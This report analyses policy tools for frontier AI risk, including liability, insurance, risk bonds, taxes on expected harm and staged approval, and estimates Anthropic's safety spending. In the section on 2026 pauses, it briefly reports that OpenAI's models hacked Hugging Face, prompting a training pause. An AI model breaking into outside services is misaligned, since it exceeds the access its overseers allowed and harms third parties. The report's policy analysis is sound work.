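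Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies. They take this as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. An exclusion could mean that insurers expect many claims, or only that they can't estimate them. If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban release.

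Investors could supply the cover instead. People who buy a catastrophe bond lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI liabilities. Investors would demand higher yields from developers whose systems could do more damage or were less predictable. They would provide the money at the start, which removes the danger that an insurer cannot pay.

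Papyshev and his co-authors designed the bonds for today's AI, not for existential threats, and a single bond would give the developer little incentive to prevent the example's catastrophe. If investors stood to lose $10 billion, they would want about $10 million a year in extra interest at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, or $1 million at 1 in 10,000. Making the model ten times safer would therefore save the developer $9 million a year but cost $230 million. The bond would create the full incentive only if investors put up the whole $1 trillion.

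### Taxes on realised and expected harm

A tax could make a developer take harm into account without a lawsuit. Guerreiro and his co-authors compare taxes on harm that has happened with taxes on harm that a regulator expects. If developers and society agree about the risk and developers can pay in full, taxing harm that has happened leads developers to make the best decisions about testing and release.

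Liability fails if developers underestimate the risk. A developer that would have to pay for the full $1 trillion of harm, but thinks the starting risk is a tenth of its true size, spends nothing on safety. It would also release the model for any profit above $100 million, although the expected harm to society is $1 billion.

If the regulator knew that the developer underestimated the risk tenfold, it could correct for this by multiplying the tax by ten. But if the developer had estimated the risk correctly, the higher tax would make it spend $461 million, twice the best budget. A tax of $10 trillion would also be far more than any developer could pay.

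A tax on expected harm avoids both difficulties for a single release decision. Suppose the regulator charges $1 billion if the developer has spent nothing on safety and $100 million if it has spent $230 million. With these charges, the developer spends the $230 million. Its own estimate of the risk to others no longer affects its bill, and it pays the tax before anything goes wrong.

The tax on expected harm works less well when the developer can first release the model to a small group and learn from the result. In the model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, a developer sells to μ people out of a population of N, and then decides whether to release more widely. The chance of learning something useful is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users who would make it certain and α is below 1. When wider use is still too risky, the best size for the test is

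μ = κ·(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the immediate net harm of adding one more user, with an adjustment for how much the future counts.

With invented values of 100 million for N, 10 million for κ, 0.5 for α and 0.05 for Λ, the best test has 625,000 users. An untaxed developer has a higher Λ because it ignores harm to others and expects good results from the test. If its Λ is 0.1, its test has 2.5 million users.

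A tax equal to the expected harm removes the first cause but not the second. To correct the second, the regulator would have to set a higher tax for more optimistic developers, but it can't observe their beliefs. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax. With an ordinary tax per user, the regulator can only set one compromise rate for all developers, so some will still choose a test of the wrong size.

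Optimism can also make a developer skip testing. In the earlier example, one more test would show whether a risk that could not be removed was zero or 1 in 1,000. The test was worth up to $200 million to society because the two possibilities were equally likely. A developer that counted all the harm but thought the higher risk had only a 10% chance of being the true one would value the test at $40 million. If the test cost $100 million, including the cost of delay, the developer would release the model without running it.

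### Limited release followed by approval

Guerreiro and his co-authors conclude that the regulator should control the size of the release directly, in two stages, which gives the best possible outcome in their model. In the invented case, the regulator first limits the release to 625,000 users. Every developer in their model is at least as optimistic as society, so each one sells up to the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After testing, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the AI model.

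The approval rule still works if a developer can't pay more than its sales revenue. Under that limit, a tax on realised harm fails in both periods, while a tax on expected harm works for the final release but not for the test. A regulator could match the approval rule with a tax that confiscated a developer's revenue whenever the developer chose the wrong number of users, but that tax would in effect be a quantity limit.

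*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that an advance tax can work without any such limit. In its model, researchers improve two competing technologies, and people learn whether each is harmful by using it. A tax equal to the expected harm at the start of the second period produces the best choices of both research and adoption, given a particular assumption about how research effort turns into success. Everyone in the model starts with the same belief about the probability of harm, whereas Guerreiro et al. let developers hold private and more optimistic beliefs.

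The two results are closer than they look. Gans applies his tax after the first period of use and chooses conditions under which nobody's first-period decisions need correcting. Guerreiro and his co-authors also find that a tax can produce the right final decision. The difference in beliefs matters for the earlier test, because an optimistic developer misjudges what the test will reveal.

If a regulator can tax only proven harms, Gans ranks liability at least as high as the tax, and the tax at least as high as a ban on adoption. Suppose one technology brings $150 million of benefits and is known to do $110 million of harm. Another brings $50 million and has a 40% chance of doing $40 million of harm. The first is better for society, with an expected net benefit of $40 million, compared with $34 million for the second. Under the tax, users choose the second, because its harm is unproven and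 they keep all $50 million. Under liability, they also count the $16 million they expect to pay for harm, so they choose the first. But if they thought the chance of harm was only 4%, they would choose the second even under liability.

The ranking applies to harms that the benefits of a sufficiently advanced technology could outweigh. Gans finds that the case for bans becomes stronger if the harm is larger than any benefit the technology could bring. Many of the catastrophes in dispute would be that large.

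The case for approval also favours the regulator by assumption, because Guerreiro and his co-authors judge every outcome by society's beliefs. In their model, the optimistic developer is therefore always wrong. A real regulator may be too pessimistic. If the true risk in the example is 1 in 10,000, requiring $230 million of safety work wastes about $140 million. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the regulator lets the developer spend nothing, society loses $670 million. On these figures, requiring the work is better on average if the regulator has more than about a 17% chance of being right.

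A limited release also has to be safe enough to try. In the theoretical model, harm is proportional to the number of users, but if one user could start an epidemic, a test on 625,000 members of the public might start one before the developer learned of the danger. And if the developer can't withdraw the AI afterwards, the two-stage rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid release.

Regulation can also discourage companies from looking for danger. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies a company that can investigate possible harm before release, though this takes resources away from developing the product. The regulator can act only after release. Suppose the product would earn $100 million, and the regulator fines the company $60 million if there is proof of harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, finding proof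 of harm only gets the company fined. If the regulator bans such products, finding proof lets the company sell the product and pay the fine, which leaves it with $40 million. A fine of $100 million would remove that incentive, because the company would have nothing left after paying it.

Figueroa and his co-authors find that when fines, bans and investigation budgets are set so that the regulator makes efficient decisions, the company has no reason to investigate. To give it one, lawmakers have to accept some worse decisions by the regulator, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. A compulsory test before wide release doesn't depend on the company's willingness to investigate, but the company may still avoid looking for dangers the test doesn't cover.

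### What a regulator or court must know

The instruments require public authorities to estimate different things, and at different times.

| Instrument | What the authority must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | What safety work a careful developer would have done | After the harm |
| Strict liability | Which model caused the harm, and how large the harm was | After the harm |
| Punitive damages | The risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, and how closely the near miss was related to it | After a near miss |
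| Shared residual liability | The same as for strict liability, plus how risky each developer is compared with the others | Before and after the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | The largest harm a model is likely to do | Before release |
| Tax on expected harm | The expected harm left after safety work and, if a limited release comes first, the developer's beliefs | Before release |
| Limited release and approval | The expected harm, the benefits, and how many users a useful test needs | Before and after the test |

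Strict liability requires the least knowledge of risk from the authorities, because developers have to estimate the risk themselves. This helps when developers know more than anyone else, are realistic about what they know and can pay for their mistakes. Guerreiro and his co-authors likewise think charges on realised harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk.

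A tax on expected harm requires an estimate of the risk but not of the benefits. If the developer in the example spends $230 million on safety work and owes $100 million in tax, it will begin the project only if it expects to earn more than $330 million. Under an approval rule, the regulator also has to estimate the benefits, including those the developer can't turn into revenue. This is more work, but it would let the regulator permit the release that is worth $400 million to everyone but only $300 million to the company.

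A government can combine these instruments. It could require approval for models that might cause a catastrophe too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and leave smaller harms to strict liability and compulsory insurance. The regulator would need to estimate the largest risks itself, but developers and insurers would estimate the rest with their own money at stake.

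## Checking a real safety budget against the criterion

An outsider judging a developer's safety budget has to rely on what the company publishes, which may be only a percentage or a list of activities. Two honest people can get very different totals from the same list because they disagree about what counts as safety work.

### What counts as safety spending

Whether to count an activity depends on the purpose of the total. To estimate how much risk remains, outsiders should count everything that reduces it, whatever the company's motive. To measure how much the company sacrifices for other people's safety, they should subtract whatever it gains in return. Suppose a $50 million research project makes a model less likely to mislead its users and also brings in $30 million of profit from customers who like the improvement. The full $50 million counts as spending that reduces risk, but the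 company sacrifices only $20 million. If the extra profit were $60 million, a company with no interest in safety would have funded the project too.

Security is hard to divide in this way. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The improved security protects both the public, since a thief might remove the model's safeguards, and the company, since the model is its most valuable property and rivals might want it.

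Moderation can cost a company revenue that its accounts don't record as spending. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $33.1 billion, so these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Faster enforcement would cost the company some of that money. But some of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety.

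### Anthropic's reported share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that 6% of the company's research and development (R&D) compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), safety here includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called the figure conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability.

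The company also gave a figure of 12%, which news outlets interpret differently. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety took 12% of the compute for R&D that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes 12% to be the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Most accounts support the first reading. On that reading, AI-driven work used at most about half of the R&D compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. The 6% and 12% figures also overlap, so adding them would count some safety work twice. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes both as "safety monitoring", which is narrower than the work Infobae lists.

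The public version of Anthropic's prospectus gives no more information about safety spending than the draft did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's costs into serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, with no separate figure for safety. The company also doesn't disclose how it decides to split compute between training, research and customers.

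The prospectus and the September post have different audiences. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to pay for safety in the prospectus, perhaps because it wants to sound like a normal company. In a post about safety, Anthropic has reason to play up how much it is willing to pay.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. This admission matters more for the marginal rule than the missing total does, because a company that doesn't know how much risk its spending removes can't know whether one more dollar would remove a dollar of expected harm.

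### A rough figure in dollars

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $356 million for the six months. If free users cost nothing, the figure would be $394 million.

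The estimate has several weaknesses. The sample week came after the half-year ended, and one week may not be typical. At the average rate for the first half, safety would have used about $14 million of compute a week. If a large training run doubled the other R&D compute in some week, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 3% without any cut in safety work. The $5.93 billion also includes internal uses of Claude, Anthropic's model, that are unrelated to R&D. If those uses made up a fifth of the total, the safety figure would fall to $285 million. The calculation also assumes that safety research uses chips of average cost.

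A larger omission is staff. Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The filters that check customers' requests are also left out if the company counts them as part of serving customers.

The table adds such items one at a time. Only the first amount comes from Anthropic's reported share. The 4% for filters comes from an example compute disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). The other assumptions are invented. The 500 safety staff would be a little under a tenth of the roughly 5,300 employees thezvi reports.

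| What the total includes | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety research | $356m | $356m |
| 500 safety staff at $1 million a year each | $250m | $606m |
| Filters on customers' requests, at 4% of all compute | $358m | $964m |
| Research that helps both safety and capability, at 10% of R&D compute | $593m | $1,557m |
| A month's delay that loses 10% of a month's revenue | $272m | $1,829m |

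The broadest total is five times the narrowest, so an outsider could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they use. Suppose the company made five major releases in the half-year, each with the same risk and the same curve as the example release. The narrowest total comes to $71 million per release, where the next dollar would remove $4.90 of expected harm, so the company is spending far too little. The broadest comes to $366 million per release, where the next dollar would remove only 26 cents of expected harm, so the company is spending too much.

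This comparison is valid only if the outsider measures the risk-reduction curve with the same definition of spending. If the curve shows what $100 million of compute and staff achieves together, an outsider who counts only the compute will misjudge the risk reduction. Dividing by the number of releases can also understate the protection each one gets. If half of the $356 million paid for general research that made all five models safer, each release benefited from $214 million of work, close to the $230 million recommended under the marginal rule.

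The safety projects that the company turned down are better evidence than its total safety budget. Suppose its staff proposed a $20 million safeguard that they expected to lower the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 6,000, and the managers refused. The safeguard would have cut the risk by 1 in 30,000, so it was worth buying if the catastrophe would do more than $600 billion of harm, which is equivalent to 60,000 deaths at $10 million per life. The managers must have thought the harm smaller, doubted their staff's estimate or ignored some of the victims, and an outsider can ask them which.

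Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so lack of money would be a weak excuse for underspending on safety. Chips are harder to get quickly. Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in the short run it may have to take extra compute for safety from customers or other research.

### What other developers disclose

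No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable share. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, but these cover incidents, not spending. Anthropic wants other developers to release similar measurements but acknowledges that there is no standard method. Without one, a developer that reported 10% could be doing less safety research than Anthropic if it counted work that Anthropic leaves out.

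*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies by what they publish instead. It finds a strong downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's published research. The author concludes that the company's reputation for safety dates mostly from 2023, but adds that the share may have fallen because the people who build products started to publish more. Publications are also a poor guide to budgets. A company could spend heavily on securing its models and publish nothing about it, since the details would help an attacker.

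### The pauses of 2026 as a cost

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time for safety, and a safety budget measured as a share of compute doesn't include such delays. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in August, then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model had done badly in safety evaluations. Anthropic delayed its new model and suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises.

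To estimate the cost of a pause, an accountant would need to know when the company would otherwise have released the model. If engineers needed another month to fix ordinary faults anyway, a month's pause for safety may cost very little. The accountant would also need to know whether the pause delayed later models and what customers used in the meantime.

The cost of a pause also depends on what happens to the idle chips. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost about $228 million a week in the first half of 2026. A pause that left a tenth of that compute idle for two weeks would waste about $46 million. But Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, and it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of compute for paying customers. If it could use the idle chips to serve customers, it might earn more during the pause than it lost, at least until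 the delay began to reduce sales.

Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have added $200 million a month to OpenAI's profit for four months, until a successor replaced it. Shelving it then costs the company $800 million. Society loses nothing if the model would have failed the release test, so an outsider should count the $800 million only as the company's loss. Shelving the model is also good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release.

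Only part of the cost of a pause that follows an accident should count as safety spending. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Suppose $20 million of better isolation would have prevented a similar accident, and the pause afterwards costs $300 million. If an outsider counts both sums as safety spending, the careless company appears to spend 15 times as much on safety as one that paid for the isolation in advance. The pause may still be the right decision once the accident has happened, but much of its cost results from the earlier mistake.

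### Rules that fix a share

Some proposals avoid these calculations by setting a minimum share of resources for safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then, which is much less demanding than 20% of whatever it would have later. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20% of its present compute is less than 1% of what it will have in three years.

OpenAI may not have delivered even that. The pledge was for its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and the company disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had not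 published a schedule for delivering the compute, so outsiders could not be sure whether it had broken the promise.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be about $2 billion for the half-year, more than five times the $356 million estimate. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the proposal covers whole budgets, not just compute, and includes ethical use as well as safety.

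A fixed share is attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to enforce it. If a law required it of every developer, each could also meet it without falling behind the others. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. A reserved share would protect safety research when a deadline approaches.

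But the right share depends on the danger and on how well safety work reduces it. Suppose two developers each have an R&D budget of $1 billion, and safety work reduces harm along the example's curve. One is building a model with $50 million of expected harm, and the other is building one with $10 billion.

| Starting expected harm | Best safety budget | Budget under a one-third rule | Loss to society from the rule |
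|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $0 | $333m | $285m |
| $10,000m | $461m | $333m | $130m |

The rule is too strict for the safer model and too lenient for the more dangerous one, though it still does much good there if the developer would otherwise have spent nothing.

A company can also reach a minimum safety share in very different ways. If it spends $60 million on safety and $940 million on capability, it can reach 20% by raising safety spending to $235 million or by cutting capability research to $240 million. Either change might reduce the danger, but the cut would not produce the additional safety knowledge a regulator might want.

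A compute budget is easier to check than most budgets. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. Dean and Larsen describe how a check might work. The company would record who used each chip, for how long and for what, then sort the work into categories such as serving customers, safeguard filters, capability research and other research. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as not advancing capability. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

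Dean and Larsen don't think this basic system could withstand determined cheating. They list executives who deceive, employees who hide work from their leaders, and companies that relabel projects without lying outright. They think stronger checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that non-capability research receives in their example, so a company's entire reported safety effort might be misclassified work.

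Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than fail to count actual capability research. This makes sense for limiting the compute that companies use to advance AI, which is their purpose, but it works less well for setting a minimum safety share. A company whose best safety research also improved its products would get no credit for that research, and a rival could meet the minimum with projects that helped neither safety nor capability.

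According to Gan, the AI Futures Project combines a minimum share for safety research with a monthly risk ceiling. The ceiling would require a developer with a dangerous model to do more than the minimum. But it would also require estimating the risk, a problem that a fixed share on its own avoids.

### Why a national shortfall is not one company's bill

Whether Anthropic's spending on safety falls far short of what is needed depends on which estimate one accepts. At the rate of the first half of 2026, its estimated compute for safety research would cost about $710 million a year. Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, which is more than 400 times that. Shulman and Thornley allot up to $10 billion over ten years to AI safety and governance, an average of at most $1 billion a year, and Anthropic alone would be spending about 70% of that maximum.

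Even if society is spending far too little, a developer's size doesn't determine its share of the cost, and the money may prevent more harm if it is spent outside the developer. If the next $10 million would prevent $20 million of expected harm when spent on the developer's safety work, but $50 million when spent on a public programme to detect new diseases, a planner would fund the programme first. The government could tax the developer to help pay for the programme, but the developer's own safety budget wouldn't need to rise.

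### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer with access to a company may still be unable to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anyone reviewing a safety budget should secure at least those two rights before starting.

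A reviewer should also check whether the developer has enough time for safety work. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that it may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A reviewer of a pre-release budget should therefore also ask about money and staff for work after release.

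Bad answers to the questions below can show that a budget is too small. Good answers make the budget more credible, but they can't prove it is large enough unless the company's risk estimates are sound.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What does the total include, and has the definition changed? | The total rises because the company has relabelled existing work |
| What period does it cover? | The company chose one week and gives no others |
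| Which harms and victims did the company count? | It counted only its own losses, or only the danger beyond what rivals create |
| How much risk did the last safeguard remove, and at what cost? | The company reports spending but has no estimate of its effect |
| Which safety projects did managers refuse or postpone? | They refused cheap projects that their own staff thought effective |
| Has a test ever delayed, limited or stopped a release? | The company fixes release dates before testing starts |
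| Is testing keeping up with new models? | Testers get less time as models become more capable |
| How widely will people use the model? | Use grows much faster than spending on safeguards |
| What happened to earlier pledges? | The company set no dates or amounts, or dropped them without explanation |
| Who checked the answers, and what could they publish? | The company can remove evidence without anyone disclosing it |
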